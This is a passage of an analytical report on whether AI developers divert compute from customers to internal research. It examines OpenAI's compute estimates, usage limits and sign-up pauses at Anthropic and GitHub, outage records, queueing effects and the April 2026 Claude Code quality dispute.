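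### OpenAI from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only large developer for which outsiders have estimates of both total compute and its split between research and serving for two years in a row. Epoch AI puts the company's fleet at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which makes G about 4.5. With the research share falling from 74 percent to 50 percent, serving compute grew more than eightfold, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000, while research compute grew about threefold. Serving compute would have shrunk only if the research share had risen above 94 percent.

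These figures are imprecise because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI relies on indirect measures (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). It estimated OpenAI's fleet from the company's electrical power, assuming that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the fleet at the end of 2025 was between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives 506,000 for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. The next table combines the two methods with the two possible research shares for 2025.

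| How Epoch AI estimated total compute | Research share in 2025 | Growth in serving compute |
|---|---|---|
| From electrical power | 50% | 8.5 times |
| From cloud spending | 50% | 6.1 times |
| From electrical power | 65% | 6.0 times |
| From cloud spending | 65% | 4.3 times |

All four results also depend on the assumption that chips are divided in the same proportions as spending. The spending figures cover a whole year, but the chip counts are for a single day in December, when the division may have been different. Research and serving may also use chips of different ages and prices. OpenAI's spending on inference rose about 4.5-fold, from $1.8 billion to about $8 billion, while its cost of revenue rose only 2.8-fold. Growth in chips could be faster than either, since newer chips give more compute for the money and the fleet in December was larger than the year's average, but eightfold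 is probably towards the high end.

Denain and Wu add that research chips perform fewer calculations per dollar than chips in a large training run, because they sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job. Research's share of the calculations is therefore likely to be smaller than its share of the spending. The share of spending matters more for customers, because a chip set aside for research doesn't serve them even when it is idle.

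OpenAI's serving compute thus grew at least fourfold in 2025 on any of these assumptions, and the research share fell. That year, OpenAI limited image generation in March and rationed capacity after launching GPT-5 in August.

### Measuring the split inside the company

No one would have to guess the research share if developers reported how they divide their compute, which is the twelfth of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The metric counts calculations instead of dollars and lists evaluation and each stage of training separately, so readers could calculate the research share directly.

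Internal inference rises as a company grows, and comparing it with external inference screens out that growth. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 H100-equivalents to run models for its own staff and 500,000 to run them for customers. If the company triples in size and otherwise works as before, it will use 150,000 for staff and 1.5 million for customers, so internal inference will still be a tenth of external. If its researchers also hand much of their work to agents, internal inference might reach 450,000, or three-tenths of external.

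The ratio can rise without any automation. If better software halved the compute needed for each customer request, and demand stayed the same, the ratio would double. The ratio also leaves out experiments, so if a developer moved a third of its serving compute into them, the ratio would change only because the external figure had fallen. The full breakdown would show what had happened.

OpenAI has published some figures on its internal inference, but not the share of its compute that this uses. *Research acceleration* (2026) values its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If the average was $2,000, a thousand researchers would use about $730 million worth in a year, or 1.5 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's cost was probably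 lower, since API prices normally include a profit.

Internal inference on that scale is too small to leave customers short, but it was growing fast. Epoch AI found that the researchers' spending on agents was doubling roughly every month. Five more months at that rate would multiply it by 32, and the thousand researchers in the example would be using the equivalent of nearly half the year's compute budget. Growth probably slowed well before then. For each workday of human labour, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays in mid-August and 5.7 in November, which is less than one doubling in about three months.

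Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. The main difficulty is sorting the compute into categories. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference but should count as training, and the same agent may work on both research experiments and features for customers. Chan and colleagues suggest using one program to label the jobs people submit to a cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents. Companies organise their research differently, so their categories might still not match. A company could also understate its automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check what companies report.

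A related metric, the thirteenth on the list, can be calculated from ordinary accounts alone. It is compute's share of all research and development spending, which should rise as machines replace paid researchers. At OpenAI, this share was between about half and two-thirds in 2024 and between 42 and 55 percent in 2025, depending on which of the estimates above one uses. It shows no sign of rising, even though OpenAI's research compute was growing fast. Pay may have grown just as quickly. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a larger training run or more expensive chips.

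Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies divide their compute, because this information is commercially sensitive. They suggest that the results could take the form of industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a large transfer at one of them. If one of five equally large developers raised its research share from 50 to 70 percent, the industry's share would rise by only 4 percentage points. An official trying to detect diversion would need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.

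OpenAI has released a little data of this kind. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research systems because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved compute to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". It didn't say what happened to the other 15 percent.

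## Usage limits, paused sign-ups and waitlists

When customers send more requests than a developer can answer, usage limits determine in advance whose requests will go unanswered. Developers often announce when a limit will change and for which customers, so limits leave a clearer public record than slow answers do.

### How limits work

Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three caps for each class of model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute (the text a customer sends) and output tokens per minute (the text the model writes). On the lowest standard tier, a customer can get up to 100,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2 and 400,000 from Claude Opus 5.5, presumably because Fable needs more compute per token.

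Anthropic enforces these caps with a token bucket. Each customer has an allowance of tokens that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each request deducts the tokens it uses. If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at r tokens a minute, the customer can use at most B + rt tokens in t minutes. With a cap of 100,000 tokens a minute, the bucket refills at about 1,667 tokens a second, so a customer that has used a full minute's allowance gets half of it back in 30 seconds. While too few tokens remain, the server refuses further requests with error code 429 and usually includes the number of seconds to wait.

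Counting refusals is a poor way to measure a shortage, though, because a customer gets the same error code after reaching its monthly spending cap ($500 on the lowest standard tier) or increasing its traffic too suddenly.

Customers move to higher tiers as they build a longer payment record. The top standard tier allows eight times as many Fable 5.2 output tokens as the lowest, and larger customers negotiate their own limits. Anthropic describes all of these figures as maximums, not guarantees, so it can provide less without changing a published number. Some developers also let customers pay more to have their requests handled first when the servers are busy. Work that can wait goes into a separate queue for large batches.

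Subscriptions work differently because the customer pays a flat monthly fee. Claude subscribers have two usage allowances. One starts with their first message and resets in full five hours later, and the other resets at a fixed time each week. Long conversations and more demanding models use up both faster. A subscriber who runs out can wait for the reset or pay for extra use. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust the limits "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users".

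GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code and sells a coding assistant called Copilot, uses session limits to prevent overload at busy times. It uses weekly limits to control the total cost of agents that run for hours, often several at once. A developer that wanted chips for research around the clock would therefore gain more by lowering the weekly limit, because lowering only the session limit mostly moves the same work to quieter hours.

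### Why limits often come before higher prices

Until subscribers reach a limit, an extra request costs them nothing, and a few can use an enormous amount. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes agents that sometimes ran all day and night on $20-a-month Claude subscriptions. If the developer raised the price for everyone, it might lose the light users, who cost it little, and keep the heavy ones, who would still be getting a bargain. A limit affects only the heavy users. For someone who always uses the whole allowance, halving it has the same effect as doubling the price per token.

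Limits are also easier to reverse than price rises. A developer waiting for a data centre to open can tighten a limit for two months and then relax it, but customers who left over a price rise may not come back. Vonk (2026) argues in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that a seller has to honour a permanent increase in limits even on its busiest day, but can end a temporary one on a date it chose.

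In the spring of 2026, companies selling flat-rate subscriptions often tightened usage limits before changing their prices. GitHub, for example, tightened its limits in April and began charging by usage in June. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, instead describes price rises as the first or only tool when demand outruns new infrastructure. This may hold for rented chips, whose price can follow the market.

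Developers tend to cut service first for the customers to whom they have promised the least and who bring in the least revenue per token. Google limited free access to its Gemini 3 model after a surge in demand in November 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering agents made by other companies under its flat-rate subscriptions and pushed users of those agents towards paying by the token. Developers usually cut service to companies with negotiated contracts last, whatever the reason for the shortage, so a cut to free users tells us almost nothing about why the developer made it.

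### Anthropic from March to May 2026

Anthropic began by encouraging customers to use Claude at quieter times. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour allowance except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Those hours are morning on the American east coast and afternoon in much of Europe, when offices in both places are open.

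On 26 March, before the promotion had ended, Anthropic tightened the limit during weekday peak hours, which the promotion had excluded. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote on X that people on the free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their five-hour allowance faster during those hours. He attributed the change to "growing demand for Claude" and said weekly limits would stay the same. About 7 percent of users would reach session limits they wouldn't have reached before. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) points out that Anthropic had advertised the promotion from its official account but left an employee to announce the tighter limit.

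Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, were the most affected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that only about 2 percent of people on the largest Max plan, which costs $200 a month, would notice a difference. Shihipar's list didn't include the business plans, Team and Enterprise.

Customers had been complaining for days by then. Some Max subscribers had seen their usage meters jump from 52 to 91 percent within minutes, and one person cancelled after a week without an explanation. Shihipar thought some extreme cases might be bugs. Claude normally saves its processing of the earlier part of a conversation in a cache. If it can't find the saved copy, it has to process the whole conversation again, which uses far more of the allowance. A count of that week's complaints would therefore mix deliberate rationing with a possible software fault. Some developers also complained in these months that Claude's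 answers had become worse.

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on 20 April, when it announced a larger compute agreement with Amazon. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability, "especially during peak hours". The week before, according to GeekWire, OpenAI had said that Anthropic made a "strategic misstep" by not buying enough compute. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, but both companies were describing an ordinary shortage of compute.

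Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen "something more like 80x growth in revenue and usage", as quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*. Amodei didn't say over what period. Going from $9 billion to $30 billion in 110 days is equivalent to growing more than fiftyfold in a year, so he may have been giving an annual rate.

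At the same event, the company announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In its own statement, Anthropic listed three changes that took effect that day:

- It doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code for the Pro, Max and Team plans and for Enterprise plans that charge by the seat.
- It removed the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max.
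- It raised the API limits for its Opus models. On the lowest tier, the cap on input tokens became 16 times as high and the cap on output tokens 10 times, going by the percentages that Schoon, in *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users*, reports.

The May reversal covered less than the March cut. The March rule had also applied to free users, who got nothing in May. Anthropic announced the removal of the peak-hour rule only for Claude Code and did not mention ordinary chats.

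### What the chips did and when

Anthropic raised the limits on the day of the announcement, but most of the chips probably became available later. Anthropic expected to have them "within the month". SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic started using it around 1 June.

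Something else must therefore have supported the higher limits for the first few weeks. Some of the chips may have arrived early, and Anthropic also credited its other recent compute deals. The company may have held capacity in reserve and released it once it knew more was coming. It could also have used some research chips to serve customers for a month, as OpenAI did after its image launch in 2025. Anthropic hasn't said which of these happened.

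Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 nearby, although either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $7.5 billion every six months, more than four-fifths of its total compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026.

The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the new capacity was to go mainly to inference for subscribers. This is plausible because Colossus 1 contains several generations of chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this mix made it poorly suited to training a large model.

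However, knowing how the new chips are used isn't enough to work out the research share. If Anthropic sent a large part of its subscribers' requests to Memphis, the chips that used to answer them would be free for other work, such as research. Research could then gain as many chips as customers did, even if all the new chips served subscribers. The higher limits are better evidence than any account of where the new chips went, because they show that customers could use more.

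### Why shortages appear at peak hours first

The March cut and the May reversal are consistent with customer demand exceeding capacity in the middle of the working day. But moving a moderate amount of compute to research can also cause a shortage only at peak hours. For example, a developer whose serving compute can answer 100 requests a second would fall short only during the weekday peak if customers sent 120 a second then and 70 at all other times.

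| Serving compute moved to research | Requests it can answer per second | Unmet demand at the peak | Unmet demand at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 of 120 | None |
| 20% | 80 | 40 of 120 | None |
| 40% | 60 | 60 of 120 | 10 of 70 |

If the developer moved a fifth of its serving compute to research, it could still meet all demand at night and at weekends. Customers would see a stricter version of the same peak-hour rule. They would notice a shortage at other times only if the developer had moved more than 30 percent of its serving compute.

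The off-peak promotion is stronger evidence against diversion than the peak-hour rule is. Research agents can do much of their work at night, so a developer in a hurry to expand its research would want those hours for itself. For two weeks in March, Anthropic offered customers twice as much use during those hours. A company short of research compute at night would have been unlikely to make this offer, though the promotion was brief and many customers may not have used the extra allowance.

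None of this shows how much compute research was using. Axios' *AI's compute wars* cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If so, research and customers were already using at least some of the same chips at different times, and research's share of compute may have been quite different in peak and off-peak hours. Some of the 7 percent may also have reached their limits only because Anthropic was protecting its minimum compute for model development.

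The company's accounts are consistent with a rise of up to 17 percentage points in research's share of its compute over the year, so demand could have exceeded its plans while that share was also growing.

### A cut that looks more like diversion

If a developer moved a large share of its chips to research, customers would lose that capacity at all hours, so weekly allowances would fall as well as peak-hour ones. If cutting free and cheap plans didn't free up enough compute, the cuts would spread to customers on expensive plans and eventually to those with contracts. The limits would stay low after new data centres opened, because the new chips would also go to research.

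Anthropic made a change later in 2026 that partly fits this pattern. On 13 May, it raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50 percent as a temporary promotion, which it kept extending. On 18 August, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent but that strong demand might make capacity tight in the coming weeks. Eleven days later, it announced a permanent increase of only 25 percent from 14 September. Reece (2026) quotes the company as describing this as "a 17% reduction in weekly limits on Claude Code" compared with the limits at the time of the announcement (1.25/1.5 = 0.83).

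This reduction applied at all hours and affected paying subscribers, including Enterprise customers who pay by the seat. It came more than three months after the SpaceX deal, in a quarter when Anthropic's compute spending grew much faster than its revenue and AI was leading about 25% of the company's research and development.

But whether the September change counts as a cut depends on the starting point, because the new limits were 17 percent lower than in June and 25 percent higher than in April. If the number of subscribers grew by a fifth over the summer, their combined allowance in September was as large as before the reduction. Anthropic had also given notice of a shortage, and on 1 November it removed the five-hour limit from its most expensive individual plan while keeping the weekly one, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained*. Ordinary demand is enough to explain all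 this, though the September change is still a better candidate for diversion of compute to research than the March change, which drew far more customer complaints.

Growing demand can also keep limits low after new chips arrive. If demand is growing severalfold a year, a new data centre may be full within weeks. An observer would need to know roughly how much capacity had arrived and how much customer use had grown before treating low limits as evidence that the developer is moving compute to internal research.

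### Closing the door to new customers

A seller can stop accepting new customers instead of giving every customer less. GitHub did both on 20 April 2026, when it paused new sign-ups for Copilot's Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, tightened the limits on its individual plans and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro (GitHub, 2026). The free plan stayed open, and existing customers could still upgrade. Two days later, GitHub extended the pause to some organisations signing up for its Business plan online.

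GitHub blamed agents, saying that customers were running long sessions, several at a time, on plans designed for lighter use. It said that "a handful of requests" now commonly cost more than the monthly price. It offered refunds to subscribers who wanted to leave, which makes sense if some of them cost more to serve than they paid.

GitHub switched to usage-based billing on 1 June. It began reopening sign-ups on 17 June, 58 days after the pause began, and let customers pay for use beyond their plan (GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026)). The reopening notice mentions new ways to pay but doesn't mention new chips. The pause seems to have given GitHub time to change a price that no longer covered its costs, and a company might pause sign-ups for that reason even if it had spare chips.

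Copilot is also a useful comparison because GitHub mostly sells access to models that other companies train. GitHub does little frontier research that it could move chips to, although its owner, Microsoft, does such research. Yet GitHub tightened limits, took a model away from customers and closed sign-ups, all on the same day. If a frontier developer had made the same changes, someone could easily have concluded that it was diverting compute to research.

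Pausing sign-ups would be a discreet way for a developer to move compute to research. Existing customers would keep their allowances and have little reason to complain. If 5 percent of them left each month and nobody replaced them, 54 percent would remain after a year (0.95¹²), and the developer could move the freed chips to research. At that rate, a pause as short as GitHub's would free only about a tenth of the capacity. A pause would be a warning sign if it lasted many months while the developer's supply of chips was growing.

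A waitlist is milder than a pause on sign-ups, since the seller lets people in gradually. After ChatGPT's launch overwhelmed OpenAI's servers, the company opened a waitlist for its first paid plan in February 2023. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) describes the waitlist as a way to manage demand while Microsoft added servers. AI systems were doing very little AI research at the time, so research automation can't have been the reason.

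Developers may use waitlists even when they have enough chips. They may want to find faults with a small group of users before admitting more, or to keep a model with strong hacking abilities away from people they haven't vetted. Anthropic gives new API customers lower limits at first, partly to prevent fraud. These restrictions can continue after a new data centre opens, so an observer who looks only for limits that outlast a shortage could mistake them for a sign that compute is moving to internal research.

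Which customers a developer admits, and when, can help show why it is limiting access. If it is short of chips, it will usually admit more people as capacity arrives, and will often let anyone who pays enough skip the queue. In a staged test, it admits people in batches and waits for the results. Under a safety restriction, it chooses customers by who they are and what they plan to do with the model, and paying more doesn't help. A developer moving chips to research might also admit the customers who pay the most, which would make its waitlist look like one caused by an ordinary shortage.

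## Slow answers, outages and complaints of weaker models

Limits and waitlists keep some requests from reaching a developer's servers. If the servers still get more requests than they can handle, customers wait longer or see error messages. The developer can also use less compute on each answer, which may make the answers worse.

### Where the delay arises

A request to a model waits in a queue until a server has room for it. The server then reads the whole prompt, which takes longer for a contract than for a one-line question, and writes the answer one token at a time. Engineers usually measure the wait for the first token separately from the gaps between later tokens.

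A server works on many customers' answers in a batch. To produce each token, its chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single customer. If fifty customers share a batch, the chips fetch the weights once and produce fifty tokens. A larger batch yields more tokens per second in total, but each customer's answer arrives more slowly. A developer that moved a tenth of its serving chips to research could therefore put the same customers into larger batches on the remaining chips, as long as those chips had enough memory. Everyone's answers would be a little slower, but nobody would reach a limit or get an error.

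The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests one after another, with requests arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time. The mean time from sending a request to getting the answer is

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity for 100 requests a second and 90 arriving, the mean time to answer a request is 1/10 of a second. If the developer moves 5 percent of that capacity to research, the mean time doubles to 1/5 of a second. It also doubles if the developer moves nothing and arrivals rise to 95 a second. The mean time depends only on the gap between capacity and arrivals, so a customer who times the answers can't tell which of the two changed.

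The delay also rises abruptly. Cutting capacity from 150 to 110 adds only 0.03 seconds, but cutting it from 100 to 91 makes the delay ten times as long, and at 90 the queue grows without end. A developer could move chips to research for months without customers noticing, and then a small further transfer could make the service very slow.

Real services are more complicated, since they run many servers and batching spreads some of the delay over the whole answer. One agent's request can take thousands of times as much work as a quick question. Developers often refuse new requests once too many are waiting, so a badly overloaded service may still answer the requests it accepts fairly quickly. Customers' software then retries the refused requests, which adds load when capacity is already short. Answers can also take longer because a new model writes more before it finishes.

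Microsoft engineers saw a mild version of the effect in their own service. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) report in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* that the number of tokens the service generated grew by 27 percent between April and June 2025. The median wait for the first token hardly changed, but a quarter of requests waited longer than 0.21 seconds in April and longer than 0.27 seconds in June. Even with Microsoft's internal logs, the engineers offered several possible reasons for the longer waits, including servers close to their limits and inefficient use of memory.

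### How long outages last and what causes them

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI posted on their status pages up to August 2024. The median incident lasted about an hour, and more than 90 percent ended within ten hours. At OpenAI and Anthropic, incidents were more common on weekdays than at weekends and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. Overload would produce this pattern, but so would engineers releasing faulty updates during working hours.

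A transfer of chips that lasts for months could still cause short outages, because the service might fail every busy morning and recover by lunch. Outsiders seldom learn the cause of each failure. Only 6 percent of the reports that Chu and colleagues collected included an explanation written after the event.

Microsoft's internal records give a better idea of the causes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified serious incidents from June 2020 to February 2024:

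| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips, networks and storage | 27.2% |
| Wrong or missing configuration settings | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Customers using the service incorrectly | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by Microsoft's operators | 12.7% |

Engineers ended 6.3 percent of these incidents by adding servers or other computing resources. Ranganathan and colleagues found a similar figure for 156 serious incidents in the spring of 2025. Engineers ended 15 of them, or just under 10 percent, by adding capacity. Failures in the software that runs the models caused about 60 percent of the 156.

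These figures probably understate how often capacity ran short. Engineers can't add chips they don't have, so they may have got through some shortages by limiting requests or waiting for demand to fall in the evening. In almost half of the 156 incidents, they only monitored the service. In about 27, servers ran out of memory or another resource. Either a shortage of chips or a few unusually demanding requests can cause this.

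Even a real lack of capacity may have a trivial cause. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than customers needed. The service slowed down as it would have if the developer had moved the chips to other work.

### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of some of its outages, and they show that many different faults can give customers the same error message. The accounts aren't a representative sample, because OpenAI's status page listed about 166 incidents in the nine months to July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

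Two of the accounts give a lack of capacity as the cause. On 30 July 2026, some ChatGPT conversations needed more processing than the available servers could provide, and OpenAI took about 87 minutes to restore service by adding and moving capacity (OpenAI, 2026). The earlier case, on 10 February, is closer to what diversion would look like. A group of servers running GPT-5.2 for paying customers had less capacity than planned because it had not fully recovered from "a prior engine reallocation" (an engine is a running copy of a model). The morning's requests then overloaded the servers for 105 minutes.

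If OpenAI had moved those engines to research, customers would have seen the same outage at the next busy hour. The company didn't say where the engines had gone. It moved capacity between customer plans while repairing the outage, so they may well have gone to another group of customers.

Software faults can also look like a transfer of chips. In two disruptions at OpenAI, the company had enough chips, but customers couldn't reach them. On 4 March, OpenAI lost many engines when a paused automatic scheduling system resumed and carried out a backlog of outdated instructions. The disruption lasted half an hour. On 14 July, a faulty routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity, and OpenAI took 40 minutes to recover.

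On 2 June, users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, got rate-limit errors even though they hadn't reached their limits. OpenAI said that a bad configuration update had disrupted the system that checks the limits, causing it to treat ordinary requests as excessive. Anyone counting these errors to track rate limits would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had tightened them.

Bad updates caused several other outages:

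- On 3 February, a configuration change broke logins. Repeated attempts to log in then added to the load and slowed recovery, and people on the Free and Go plans had the most trouble (OpenAI took nearly three hours to recover fully).
- On 12 February, a routine update at OpenAI removed a setting needed to direct requests. At worst, the rate of successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35 percent.
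- On 25 July, engineers at OpenAI reversed an incompatible update, and an automatic system installed it again about an hour and a half later.

Free users fared worse than subscribers in the February login failure, even though the original problem was unrelated to a shortage of chips. This is a reason to avoid drawing strong conclusions from which customers suffer most.

Some of the longest outages began at suppliers. On 23 July, a supplier's maintenance work cut off network traffic to one region. Its defences against cyberattacks then blocked legitimate traffic, and OpenAI needed almost seven hours to recover. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) describes how a power failure at a cloud company's data centre disrupted ChatGPT for more than seven hours in December 2024. A supplier problem on 21 July 2026 stopped people from signing in, but those already signed in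 could carry on, and OpenAI said the models were not directly affected.

A developer can describe the fault behind an outage accurately and still leave out part of the cause. Suppose a fault disables a tenth of the servers in the queue example while 90 requests arrive each second. A service with capacity for 130 requests a second drops to 117, and its mean time rises only from 0.025 to 0.037 seconds. A service with capacity for 100 drops to 90, and its queue grows without end. If the developer had earlier moved capacity for 30 requests a second from the larger service to research, the fault would trigger the outage, but customers would notice it because of the transfer. After the July shortage, OpenAI said it would check its reserve capacity before and after moving any.

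### Counting outages

More frequent outages might suggest that a developer has less spare capacity. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports Ookla's analysis of complaints from people in the United States to its outage-tracking site, Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which an AI service received more than ten times its own median number of complaints. Four services had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT had 2.

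Rapid growth in users can inflate this count. Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025. If those months lowered its median, an ordinary bad day in 2026 could pass the threshold because many more people were using Claude. Still, Claude's problems were real, and Ookla found that they clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models.

Incident counts from status pages are even harder to interpret. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one incident open during 58 percent of the hours in July 2026 and 9 percent in August. Yet Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that ChatGPT had 99.64 percent uptime over the 90 days to early September, equivalent to about eight hours of downtime. Most of the open incidents must therefore have been minor or affected other products. Claude's website had 99.4 percent uptime, equivalent to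 about 13 hours of downtime.

Uptime figures can also understate disruption. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI counted a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of a full one, so a ten-hour failure affecting some users would count as three hours of downtime.

Outages at several companies on the same day may have a shared cause. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. News coverage blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's public incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a cause. A problem at a common supplier would still be a likelier explanation than three companies moving chips to research at the same time.

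### Spending less compute on each answer

A developer can avoid slow answers and outages by using less computation for each answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much they write. If the average response falls from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, the same chips can answer almost twice as many requests. The model may then make mistakes on difficult programming tasks, even if it answers simple questions just as well.

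The developer can also send more requests to a smaller model. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim said that ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses which model answers each question, and that Anthropic had started using Sonnet, a smaller model, as its default. A small change to the rule that assigns requests to models could free many chips without altering the models themselves.

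Compressing the weights is harder for customers to notice. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but they can round it to 8 or 4. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes of memory instead of 2,000, so it fits on fewer chips, and each chip spends less time fetching weights. The rounding introduces small errors, which may hardly matter in conversation but can add up over a long calculation. The developer can keep the model's name and price the same.

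All three methods have legitimate uses, because customers also like quick, cheap answers. Quality can also fall without anyone trying to save compute. Chen and colleagues attributed 10.7 percent of Microsoft's serious incidents to poor responses, and found that faulty chips sometimes made models produce gibberish.

### The dispute over Claude in April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, claimed that the tool used to read several files before editing anything, but that between late February and early March it began to read less, make more mistakes and need more correction. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Laurenzo called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

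Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data. Laurenzo had linked the decline to shallower reasoning, but Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning, which is different from reducing it. This answers only part of the complaint, because anyone can count the files the tool reads before an edit without seeing its reasoning. Cherny also confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March. He said Anthropic did this because some users thought Claude used too many tokens, and that it had announced the change in a pop-up.

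An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. On 23 April, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. The last column gives their probable effect on Anthropic's costs.

| Change | Dates | Anthropic's reason | Compute per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Very long waits | Lower |
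| Claude discarded old reasoning after an idle hour, and a bug made it do so at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption of old sessions | Probably higher |
| New instruction to write short messages | 16 to 20 April | Wordy answers from Opus 4.7 | Lower |

The bug would have been a poor way to free up chips, because it also stopped the servers from using the cached part of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowances unexpectedly fast. The bug began on the same day as the tighter peak-hour limits, so either could have caused the problem.

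The lower default effort saved compute, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic's denial can still be true, because the model was the same and customers could turn the effort back up, although most left it at medium. Anthropic returned the default to high on 7 April, during a compute shortage and a month before it announced the SpaceX data centre deal. The higher setting used more compute per request, so the timing would have been odd if the lower one had been mainly a way to ration chips, but angry customers may have left the company little choice.

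Anthropic's account doesn't explain everything users reported. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before any of the three changes. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in early February that let Claude decide how much to reason. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was "extremely sloppy" even with effort at its maximum. The bug could explain that, but the lower default effort setting can't.

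Willison (2026) concluded that real problems were behind the complaints but that the models themselves were not the cause. Gergely instead suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse because it was short of capacity, since the weaker version reduced the load on its servers. Anthropic was certainly short of capacity at the time, but its detailed account of the faults is stronger evidence than the timing. Even if Gergely was right, the episode would show only that Anthropic had too few chips for its customers, not that it had moved chips to research.

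### Testing models from outside

In April, Nolan (2026) reported two outside measurements in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, but they did little to settle the dispute. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two different models, so it can't show whether either got worse after its release. TrustedSec, another security company, tracked Claude's work over time, and its chief executive, Dave Kennedy, told Forbes that code quality had fallen by 47 percent. That figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how the firm weighted them or whether the tasks stayed the same.

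A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions every week, with the same settings, and compare the scores. This would take a lot of questions. If a change lowered a model's score from 70 to 67 percent, and each round had 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, so the fall could easily be luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester would need about 3,800 questions per round if the two rounds were independent. Repeating the same questions reduces that number, because some are always easy and others always hard. When Anthropic examined its instruction to write short messages, it found a 3 percent drop on one test, a problem its earlier tests had missed.

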